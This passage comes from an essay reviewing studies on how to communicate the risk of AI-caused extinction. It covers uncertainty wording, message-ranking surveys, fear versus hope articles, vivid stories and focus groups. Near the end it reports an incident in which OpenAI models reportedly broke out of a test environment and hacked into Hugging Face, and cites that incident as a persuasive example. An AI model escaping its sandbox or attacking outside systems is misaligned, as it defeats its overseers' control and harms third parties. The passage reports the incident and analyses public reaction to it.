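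Speakers have some choice about which kind of uncertainty their audience hears. "I put it at 10%", "experts range from 2% to 95%" and "nobody knows" can all be honest descriptions of the same situation. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, sources tend to be less credible when experts contradict each other than when they all agree that there is uncertainty. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* arguably benefited from this difference, since its signatories endorsed the same warning despite their very different estimates.

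Saying "nobody knows" risks making a warning less credible. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 6,489 people, reported in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. People trusted information less, and used it less, when told that the evidence behind it was of low or uncertain quality. Someone who warns about extinction and then concedes that the evidence is thin is telling people much the same thing.

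### After a forecast fails

Trust measured a minute after people read a message does not show how it would change if the forecast later looked wrong. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019) tested for this change with 291 people and an imaginary volcano. A volcanologist said that lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 km, or that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or gave both the word and the number. Participants rated the volcanologist's expertise and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

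Credibility fell in every group, most for "unlikely" and least for "20% likelihood", although the lava was equally strong evidence against both forecasts. Putting the word before the number, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", removed much of the number's advantage. In two further experiments, on floods and forest fires, forecasts with a range of 10–30% kept about as much credibility as those with a single figure of 20%, and narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference.

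The researchers' explanation is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so its occurrence feels like a contradiction. A number directs attention less strongly to one outcome. A later poster, *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2018), reported that people judged forecasts less correct when the wording pointed away from the eventual outcome. It also noted that numbers do not consistently outperform words when the stated probability is high.

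That exception matters for AI because a campaigner is more likely to face the opposite failure, in which a predicted disaster does not happen. Jenkins and colleagues note that an earlier experiment of theirs found no difference between words and numbers when a "likely" event failed to occur. None of the volcanologists in the 2019 experiment said that the lava *would* reach 3.5 km, so the results do not show how much credibility a forecaster who expressed certainty would have lost.

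Two vaccine experiments come closer to comparing certain and hedged messages. In Dries, McDowell and colleagues' *When evidence changes*, 800 people read a fictitious health authority's announcement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, a finding that was later overturned. Admitting uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result by Batteux and colleagues. When a vaccine turned out to be less effective than a government representative had said, trust in the representative fell less if the first message had conveyed uncertainty. But both experiments tested reassurances that proved too optimistic, and people may be more forgiving of a false alarm, which leaves them safer than they expected.

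If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit the forecaster, so the public can only see such a warning fail or remain unresolved. Anyone alive in 2036 would know that "AI will kill everyone by 2035" was false. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" can't be proven false until somebody builds it, so the condition protects the speaker's reputation as long as listeners remember it.

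A probabilistic warning is hard to refute. Suppose a listener thinks the true chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If ten years pass safely, the odds between the two figures shift only from 1:1 to 0.90:0.99, so the listener should still think there is a 48% chance that the higher figure was right. Real audiences may judge the forecaster more harshly. The volcanologist who said 20% also lost credibility, even though events correctly given a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

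### How far the results carry over to AI

Most of the claims in these experiments concerned the size of something that certainly exists. Britain has unemployed people whether the figure is 1.4 million or 1.5 million, and even Howe's best case was a foot of sea level rise. With AI extinction, the best case is that it never happens, so an honest statement of the full range gives a reluctant listener a reason to stop worrying. Howe's 7.9-point gain is therefore a poor guide to what a campaigner would gain by adding a best case to a warning about AI.

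The volcano is a better comparison, since the lava would either reach the line or not. Before anyone knew the outcome, the forecaster's choice of a word, a number or a range made no consistent difference to credibility. However, the volcanologist could cite the volcano's recent history, while a forecaster of human extinction has no past cases to cite. Jenkins and colleagues expected people to prefer wide ranges for less predictable events, but found no sign of this when they compared fires with floods. That is mild evidence that audiences don't punish unjustified precision, but fires and floods both happen every year, unlike human extinction.

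The comparison groups are a bigger problem. Dries and colleagues note in their 2026 meta-analysis that some control messages expressed certainty while others merely left uncertainty out. "There are 1,484,000 unemployed people" leaves it out, and most readers accept the figure without wondering how sure the statisticians are. "Superintelligent AI will kill everyone" is a confident prediction that experts openly dispute. A hedge could reduce trust in the first statement but increase it in the second. Most of the studies also used invented communicators whom no rival contradicted, whereas if a real campaigner leaves out the disagreement among experts, someone else will probably mention it.

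The effect may also depend on what listeners already believe. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that admitting uncertainty would lower trust among people whose beliefs fit the evidence and raise it among people whose beliefs conflict with it. Their data supported this on both topics tested. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such split between supporters and opponents of immigration, perhaps because a net migration figure is consistent with the beliefs of both. If the 2025 result holds for AI, hedging would lose a speaker some trust with an audience like the one at Harvard, whose average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was already 50%, and would help most with people who think AI catastrophe is science fiction.

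## Do extinction warnings move people less than warnings about jobs or children?

Extinction came last in both of the main studies that compared it with other AI dangers as a reason for the public to act. One tested short messages on Americans in October 2025, and the other tested arguments on British adults in March 2026. Both varied the subject of the warning but did not control how certain it sounded, so they are better evidence on whether to campaign on extinction than on whether to say "will" or "could".

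### Eighteen messages on six subjects

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, ran the American test with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that 1,063 people judged 18 messages, three on each of six subjects. In this MaxDiff test, each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random.

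| Subject | Overall result | Groups that responded more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Close behind jobs in effectiveness | People aged 65 and over; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst | People aged 35 to 44 |
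| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth |

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the worst performer "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the detailed results. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and the youngest adults preferred it to two other subjects.

The three messages on each subject used different tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the subject mattered more than the tactic, though a plain statement of the risk worked best for jobs and children.

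Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner might say about a subject, however many people judge them. On mental health, one message accounted for the subject's entire negative score. It was written in the voice of a chatbot user and read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". The other two messages averaged zero. Existential risk also had only three messages, and a different three might have scored higher or lower.

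The message about jobs won, but people who find it the most compelling might still never write to a representative. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

### The arithmetic of a MaxDiff score

Each person answered 15 questions with four messages each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times (60/18). Across the sample, each message appeared some 3,500 times. When a person picks the best and worst of four messages, their answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving out only the order of the two messages they didn't pick.

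The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown.

Scores range from −1, if everyone always picks a message as worst, to 1, if everyone always picks it as best. If people chose at random, a message's score would typically differ from 0 by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the sample was large enough to detect small differences in preference.

Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must add up to zero. If one subject scores above zero, another must score below zero, and one of the six has to finish last even if all 18 messages are excellent. A score of zero means that people picked a message as best and worst about equally often, not that it had no effect.

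Analysts often fit a statistical model to the choices instead of counting them, but this does not remove the problem. In the usual model, each message *i* has an appeal *u*ᵢ, and the chance that someone picks it as the best of the four on the screen is

P(*i* is best) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over those four messages. Adding the same constant *c* to the appeal of every message multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*c*), which cancels out. The choices are exactly the same whether every message is powerful or every message is feeble.

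Two invented sets of results show why this matters to a campaigner. Suppose a separate experiment measured how many percentage points warnings about each subject added to support for AI regulation.

| Subject | If all the messages work | If most of them backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +2 |
| Children | +11 | +1 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | +9 | −1 |
| Inequality | +8 | −2 |
| Mental health | +7 | −3 |
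| Existential risk | +6 | −4 |

Both columns have the same order and the same gaps, so either could have produced the ranking that Seismic found. If the first column were correct, a campaigner who cares mainly about extinction could still gain 6 points by talking about it. If the second were correct, every message about extinction would do harm. Researchers need a group that sees no message to tell these cases apart, and a MaxDiff exercise does not have one.

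What people thought they were ranking also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues say they aimed to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but they describe the choice as one between more and less compelling messages. Nobody measured whether respondents acted, and in the AI Impacts poll, how compelling people found an argument poorly predicted even changes in belief.

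### Three explanations for last place

Trippenbach and colleagues expected extinction to do badly, for three psychological reasons.

The paper's first reason is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to their existing beliefs. The paper suggests that the sentence "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will therefore catch people's attention, but that they will then reject it.

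Another reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling. Many extinction scenarios depend on AI systems that improve themselves at an accelerating pace. A reader who imagines steady progress instead will find these scenarios unrealistic.

The last is the self-reference effect. People remember information better and engage with it more when they can connect it to their own lives. Most people have had a job or worried about a child, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

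The paper says that these explanations are inferred from research on other subjects and that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Its MaxDiff results bear on them indirectly.

The results give little support to the idea that people avoid thinking about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. When focus groups discussed harm to children, they kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. The paper also cites *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion. If reminders of death reliably made people reject a message, that film should have failed. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute its success to the self-reference effect, since viewers had seen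 pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, familiarity can outweigh the fear of death, and familiarity alone might be enough to explain the ranking.

The self-reference effect fits the top of the table well but the results by group less well. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs, although many of them have retired. People without children ranked messages about children second. The paper suggests that older people worry on behalf of their grandchildren, which is plausible, but if the effect includes harm to relatives, it covers almost any harm, including extinction. Messages about jobs and children may stand out because people can picture the harm, rather than because it would happen to them.

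The results do not test exponential growth bias. A test would need to check whether people who understand compound growth find extinction warnings more convincing than people who don't.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but were rare throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of Raine's death. This suggests that a tragedy can prompt people to look up regulation, which the experts' statement did not do. The comparison is odd, though, because the statement warned about the future, while Raine's death had already happened and led to a lawsuit, which gave people something to search for.

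### A British trial in which the environment came first

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, set out to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The lab planned to tell different groups about different harms, then record what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. According to the proposal, there are no mass demonstrations for AI accountability of any kind. This weakens Seismic's argument from the lack of a mass movement after three years of extinction warnings, since years of headlines about jobs didn't produce one either.

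The Lab preregistered its plans for the finished trial, which had 3,467 participants. The trial tested 11 arguments, including ones about environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligence. According to *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, an article by the Lab's staff in Amherst Indy, environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction ranked last. Job losses ranked much lower than environmental harm, although people mention them most often without prompting.

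Secondhand summaries of the trial give scores on an index of willingness to act, which can be set beside the American ranking.

| Subject | Seismic's MaxDiff, United States | Social Change Lab's index, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children or relationships | Second of six (children) | 38 (relationships) |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

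Extinction came last in two countries, in tests that used different methods and compared it with different subjects. The American result is therefore less likely to be due to three unusually weak messages or to the MaxDiff method. The ranking of the other subjects is much less consistent. Jobs came first in a test without environmental messages but fell well behind in one that included them. The British trial covered relationships without singling out children, so it cannot confirm that children are a strong subject.

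The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each argument against the best one. If so, like MaxDiff scores, it doesn't show how large any argument's effect was. Extinction's score of 14 is not the percentage of people who acted. Suppose the index is a simple share of the leading argument's effect. If reading about the environment raised willingness to act by 20 percentage points, then reading about extinction raised it by 2.8. If the environment added only 3 points, extinction added about 0.4, and a campaigner would have little reason to prefer either. An index that combined several measures would need a different calculation, so extinction was not necessarily a seventh as effective as the environment.

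More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Signatures are better evidence than asking people what they would do, but signing takes only a few seconds and may not predict later action. The total also combines people who read about different harms, so it does not show that those who read about extinction refused to sign. Nor does it show that any of the arguments worked, because some people would have signed without reading anything.

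If the Lab divided its participants evenly among the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one. With a quarter of people signing, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to 7 points between two groups of that size. The 11 arguments form 55 pairs, so a few larger gaps would appear even if every argument were equally good. The difference between the top and bottom of the index is therefore more trustworthy than the exact order in between.

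### What predicts action and what causes it

The Lab calls environmental harm a "predictor," which could mean two things. Reading about data centers' water use may have made people more willing to act, an effect that random assignment can show. Or people who worried about the environment before the trial may have been more likely to sign petitions, since environmental groups have spent decades asking them to. In that case, a campaign about water use would reach experienced activists without creating new ones.

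There is good reason to think the environment is an effective subject anyway. A data center has a specific location, and a council can refuse permission for it. The same article, as reposted by Transcend, cites a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having a data center near them, 48% of them strongly, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. The objections were mostly about water, energy, land, noise, pollution and the lack of community consent. People worried about extinction have no site to picket and no obvious local official to complain to. Part of extinction's low score may therefore be because ordinary people have nothing they can do about it, rather than because they don't believe the warnings or don't care.

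The results on emotions call for similar caution. People who felt angry were more likely to act, whereas fear, anxiety and fatalism did not predict action. But the Lab randomly assigned only the arguments, not the anger, and politically active people may be quicker to anger about whatever they read. We therefore can't conclude that extinction warnings fail because they frighten people instead of making them angry. The finding gives campaigners a reason to test an angrier extinction message, such as one about executives gambling with other people's lives, but it doesn't show that such a message would work.

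The timing may have affected the results too. Participants expressed more anger about child safety in their open-ended answers during the week when a scandal over sexualized images made by the chatbot Grok peaked. The harms might have ranked differently in an earlier or later trial, though it would take a large shift to move extinction out of last place.

Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. In the American test, weapons of mass destruction also outranked existential risk. People seem to worry more about extinction when the message starts from a danger they recognize, so campaigners who want to raise that concern might do better to begin with weapons.

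### Concern about catastrophe does not displace other concerns

Some critics of extinction warnings complain instead that they distract the public from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines, some presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, some describing its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and some emphasizing its benefits.

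The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms throughout, which is consistent with extinction's low ranking in the other two studies.

These experiments add to the rankings by showing that a warning about catastrophe can increase people's worry even though the subject ranks last among their concerns. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, however, and not willingness to act, so a reader who accepts all three sets of results could conclude that extinction headlines worry people without getting them to do anything.

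These studies also tested for distraction only in individual readers. A person can worry about two harms at once more easily than a newspaper can lead with both or a legislature can debate both at the same time. If extinction warnings crowd other harms out of news coverage or legislative debate, a survey of individual readers will not detect it.

The study varied the subject of its headlines. It did not compare a headline saying that AI will end humanity with one saying that it could, so the rise in concern cannot be attributed to either wording.

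### Why some campaigners talk about extinction anyway

The people who warn about extinction know that it is not the public's first worry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) cites Seismic's finding that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, and describes campaigners who still take that message to a mass audience. Their reasoning amounts to a reply to the MaxDiff test, although they were explaining their own work to a reporter and not responding to the test.

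Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a British nonprofit that has won public backing from more than a hundred parliamentarians. He says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public". If he is right, a low ranking is a reason to spend more on the subject. People have heard about machines taking jobs all their lives, and in a MaxDiff question they have a few seconds to compare that with something they may never have considered. ControlAI pays popular video makers to close the gap. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

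A high view count shows that people watched a video, but not that it persuaded them. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators that one of his videos did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. Trippenbach and colleagues expect blunt messages about death to attract attention like this, but they also expect people to dismiss them afterward. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, says he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and his viewers may have watched to the end and agreed with him.

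Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, says that when he tells strangers in bars, airports and taxis "I think we might all die", they ask him to explain. Terror management theory predicts that they would avoid the subject. However, he is a friendly person talking face to face with people who have agreed to chat, and he can answer their questions, which a printed slogan can't do. His sentence is also hedged twice, with "I think" and "might". If it works, that supports raising the subject of extinction, but not expressing certainty about it.

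Campaigners could add that an average is the wrong measure for a small movement. If 10% of people picked the extinction message as best whenever they saw it, and the other 90% picked it as worst half the time and as neither best nor worst otherwise, its MaxDiff score would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35, which is very poor. But a group looking for volunteers may need only the one person in ten who prefers that message to all the others. A politician who needs a majority would judge the message differently. Seismic reports results by age and politics, which helps a little, but those breakdowns would not reveal a minority scattered across the groups.

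The deeper disagreement is about policy. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that extinction is a real danger, but they want campaigners to start with jobs and children. They think pressure over those harms could lead to safety testing, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protection, which governments could then use against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit that progress could stall at something like age limits for chatbots.

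Somebody who thinks audits and liability rules would prevent a catastrophe has good reason to follow their advice. But MIRI wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and a campaign about chatbots and children seems unlikely to produce one. A message that convinces fewer people that a halt is needed may be worth more to MIRI than one that convinces many people of something else. Neither ranking can show whether it is, because both measured how ready people were to act on AI in general, not which policy they would demand.

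### What a ranking of subjects implies about certainty

Extinction's last place doesn't show that speaking with certainty fails, because Trippenbach and colleagues kept their messages similar in length but report no attempt to make them equally certain. If the messages about jobs described something already happening while those about extinction said what "could" happen, extinction might have lost partly because it sounded less sure. If the extinction messages were the more categorical ones, they might have lost because they sounded overconfident. A gap of 0.3 between the two scores could be 0.2 from the subject plus 0.1 from the difference in certainty, or 0.4 from the subject minus 0.1 because the difference in certainty favored extinction.

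The paper suggests that a sentence as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may fail, but it bases this on terror management theory, not on a comparison of wordings. Even if the theory is right, it gives little reason to hedge, because a hedged warning like "AI could kill everyone" also reminds readers that they will die.

Subject and certainty are also hard to separate outside surveys. A campaigner can say with certainty that a teenager has died or that a company has laid people off, because these things have already happened. Extinction hasn't happened, so a speaker who wants to sound equally sure about it has to assert a forecast, and the listener has to decide whether to trust it. Messages about present harms may therefore have an advantage in certainty that a message about extinction can't gain by saying "will" instead of "could". This advantage isn't always enough, since the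 line about the AI therapist was in the past tense and still did terribly.

The British finding was that people who felt fatalistic were no more likely to act, so a campaigner has reason to worry if a categorical warning makes listeners feel that nothing can be done. A conditional warning might avoid this by naming something that people could still prevent. But the Lab compared different harms, not different wordings, so the idea that "will kill everyone" makes people more fatalistic than "could kill everyone" is still a guess.

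In Seismic's test, changing the subject of a message made more difference than changing the tactic. If certainty works like the tactics Seismic tried, a campaigner may gain more by choosing a better subject, such as weapons or the conduct of AI companies, than by changing how certain a warning sounds.

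## What makes a warning of AI catastrophe believable?

People who reject warnings of AI catastrophe often object to something specific, such as the timing or a comparison with nuclear war. Researchers and campaigners have tried to overcome this disbelief with a more frightening tone, a story about one victim, well-known speakers and a real incident. None of them set out to vary how certain the warning was, but their results suggest roughly how much more certain wording could achieve.

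### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, pandemics and nuclear war, and why. It then sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, with some comments falling under more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | One such comment, in brief |
|---|---|---|
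| Other priorities matter more | 36% | AI is "not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are a bigger danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | AI will always rely on humans |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace the technology |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | A computer can't become sentient |
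| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many movies |

The statement probably prompted many of the comments about other priorities by naming pandemics and nuclear war. Many people replied that AI is less serious than those risks. Rethink Priorities points out that these people might still support action on AI. Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half cited other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half.

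A categorical warning answers this objection only for people who believe it. If they were certain that AI would kill everyone, they would hardly put climate change first. The 23.4% who denied that AI would cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed, and several of them worried about other harms from AI. A speaker who replaces "risk of extinction" with "will kill everyone" contradicts such people more forcefully without giving them a new reason to change their minds.

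The people who said "not yet" often thought AI in 2023 was too weak to worry about. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. The volcano experiments did not test this kind of failure, in which the predicted disaster doesn't come. More certainty about the outcome would not have persuaded this respondent, who wanted to know why the danger was any closer than in 1984.

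These comments are limited evidence. People often make up reasons for an opinion after they have formed it, so someone whose objection has been answered may find another. The sample was also not weighted to represent the country. Finally, the statement refers only to "risk", so respondents had little reason to call it overconfident, but a categorical version might have drawn that complaint too.

### Fear, credibility and faith in regulation

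For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk. All three explained that future systems may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because they get out of control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The articles differed in tone and in how much readers learned about solutions, but all three presented catastrophe as a possibility.

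Roniger randomly assigned each reader an article, then asked about their views, the emotions they had felt, how credible they found the article and how well they thought regulation would work. Their emotions and beliefs depended partly on the article and partly on the readers themselves, so the last column of this table shows only correlations.

| Outcome | Effect of the assigned article | What went with a higher score |
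|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fear article raised it most, then mixed, then hope | Fear; finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal AI agency | All three raised it, with no significant difference among them | Fear; believing that regulation works; finding the article credible |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear article raised it most | Fear; less hope; being older; being female |
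| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Fear and hope articles raised it slightly | Fear or hope |

The fear article substantially changed the share of people who gave extreme ratings of the existential risk from AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers rated the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. If the four groups were equal in size, the 2% and 9% represent about 6 and 27 people out of 300 per group, and the gap is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

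Readers found the fear article less credible, yet it raised perceived risk the most. In Roniger's analysis, fear pushed perceived risk up and the loss of credibility pulled it partway back down:

total effect = effect through fear + effect through credibility.

If the fear article gained 0.8 points through fear and lost 0.2 through lost credibility, its net gain would be 0.6. Restoring its credibility without making it less frightening would recover the 0.2, but that may be impossible because the sentences that frightened readers may be the ones they doubted.

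The split into two effects also assumes that fear and credibility caused people's views. Somebody who already thought AI was dangerous would probably report more fear and find the article more believable, whatever it said. The link between supporting regulation and believing that it works has the same weakness, since few people favor a policy they expect to fail and many come to think well of a policy because they favor it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports a similar correlation from a survey that asked about EU rules. Support for legal regulation was mostly associated with how adequate respondents judged policy to be. Interest in AI and searching for information were associated with knowing about the rules, but not directly with supporting them.

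Roniger wrote only one article for each tone, so the hope article's effect may have come from something other than its tone, such as its information about solutions. Roniger also warns that the dissertation tested many things without firm hypotheses, which makes the smaller findings less trustworthy.

Even so, the results suggest that the best message depends on the campaigner's goal. An organization seeking a pause has some reason to frighten people. One seeking a new regulator also has to persuade them that a regulator would help, and a warning that presents the danger as certain may not do that. Liberals in the Engagious focus groups described below had a similar doubt. They liked specific safety rules but feared that companies would flout them or that the government would enforce them badly.

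### Stories with a victim

A warning can also be more convincing when it is easier to picture. In a study led by Tabi Ward, described in the post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk. The risks included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

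Concern rose after every story, and it rose slightly more after those with an individual victim (a difference of 0.06 on the study's scale of concern, p = 0.016). Participants also rated these stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed about 0.04 of the 0.06 to vividness. (A caption in one copy of the post calls them less vivid, but the post's text and estimates contradict it.) As with the emotions Roniger measured, participants rated vividness themselves, so people who were more worried to begin with may have found the stories more vivid.

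The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one that described a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports. Evidently, a story about a harm can work even if the harm hasn't happened. But people know what a poisoning looks like, while human extinction would have billions of victims and resembles nothing anyone remembers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* acknowledges that this makes extinction hard to show through one person. A commenter on the post doubts that the finding applies to extinction at all, because a scenario detailed enough to be vivid seems to backfire.

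Two experiments on other subjects give that worry some support. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives with suggestions from an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack that disabled satellites. Compared with participants who read an expert-written story on the same issue, those who wrote about themselves felt closer to the risk, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. They also supported the relevant policy more, by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

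Some participants doubted the same details that made these stories concrete. The 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints. Of 78 substantive complaints about the satellite story, 29 concerned plausibility, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet plausibility complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where policy views moved more. Some doubt about a story evidently doesn't stop it from changing views on average, which fits Roniger's finding that the least credible article raised perceived risk the most. Nobody knows whether the people who complained were persuaded.

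Ashkinaze and colleagues think that opinions on satellite security moved more than opinions on science funding because few people had settled views on satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. If this explanation is right, vivid stories about AI may have less effect on policy views now that AI is constantly in the news.

Each added detail also makes a scenario clearer but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a story about extinction has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A writer who says that events *will* unfold this way is probably wrong, even if extinction itself is likely. Presenting the same story as one way it *could* happen claims less and leaves it just as easy to picture. None of these researchers compared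 the two versions, but nothing in their results suggests that a vivid story has to be told as certain.

### Company leaders and a real incident

Campaigners often cite the people who build AI to make their warnings more credible. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in which this worked with only half the audience. The first round was held on July 28 and 29 and the second on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned dials as they heard a script in favor of safety rules. The script started with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, because Engagious expected that agreeing with people about these problems would make them more willing to listen to a warning about catastrophe.

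In the first round, the script told people to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The script failed to make catastrophe plausible, but participants supported the six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Between the rounds, news emerged that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported. In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with a short account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. It also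 says that the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

This is suggestive but weak evidence. Engagious published no dial scores and did not say how many people took part. If each group had eight to ten members, a typical size, each round had fewer than 50 people. Engagious did not randomly assign people to scripts, and the second script differed in other ways. It included an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. It also replaced the argument that AI is making people dumber, which AI users had not accepted about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the rest of the script more believable.

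The incident still most likely explains the change in how people saw catastrophe, since participants reacted to it directly. The line about Hollywood may have helped by giving them something to compare the incident to. In the second round they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. The line probably did not help by answering a common objection, since only 2.9% of the people who rejected the 2023 statement had called AI risk science fiction.

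A poll from May 2026 suggests one possible reason the executives didn't persuade conservatives. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. His warnings resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the danger, and several remarked without prompting that he was building what he warned about. A person can distrust Musk as a manager and still believe his warning. But the fact that he is building AI also gives listeners a reason to doubt the warning, since they might expect someone who really foresaw disaster to stop.

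Evan Hubinger's warning from inside Anthropic met similar suspicion. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and has no AI company to promote, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios. Engagious did not test a warning from anyone like Hinton, so conservatives may have been rejecting technology executives, or just these three, rather than experts in general. Citing experts may not help, though, since the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising the public's estimates in the AI Impacts polls.

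The Hugging Face incident also led to a dispute over how to describe it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the agents had created several AI "civilizations" through their activity on message boards. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that critics accused Patel of distracting people from OpenAI's responsibility, though the article's author thought the human terms made the attack easier for laypeople to understand. An experiment by Hou and colleagues somewhat weakens the critics' objection. It had people rank the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, and found evidence that describing AI in human terms makes little or no difference to how much responsibility people assign to developers. However, the passages used in the experiment were neutral explainers and did not describe an attack.

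### Evidence in place of certainty

A little probability theory shows why an incident might persuade people whom a warning does not. Listeners should update their beliefs by asking how much more likely they would be to hear something if AI were dangerous than if it were not:

new odds = old odds × P(hearing it | dangerous) / P(hearing it | not dangerous).

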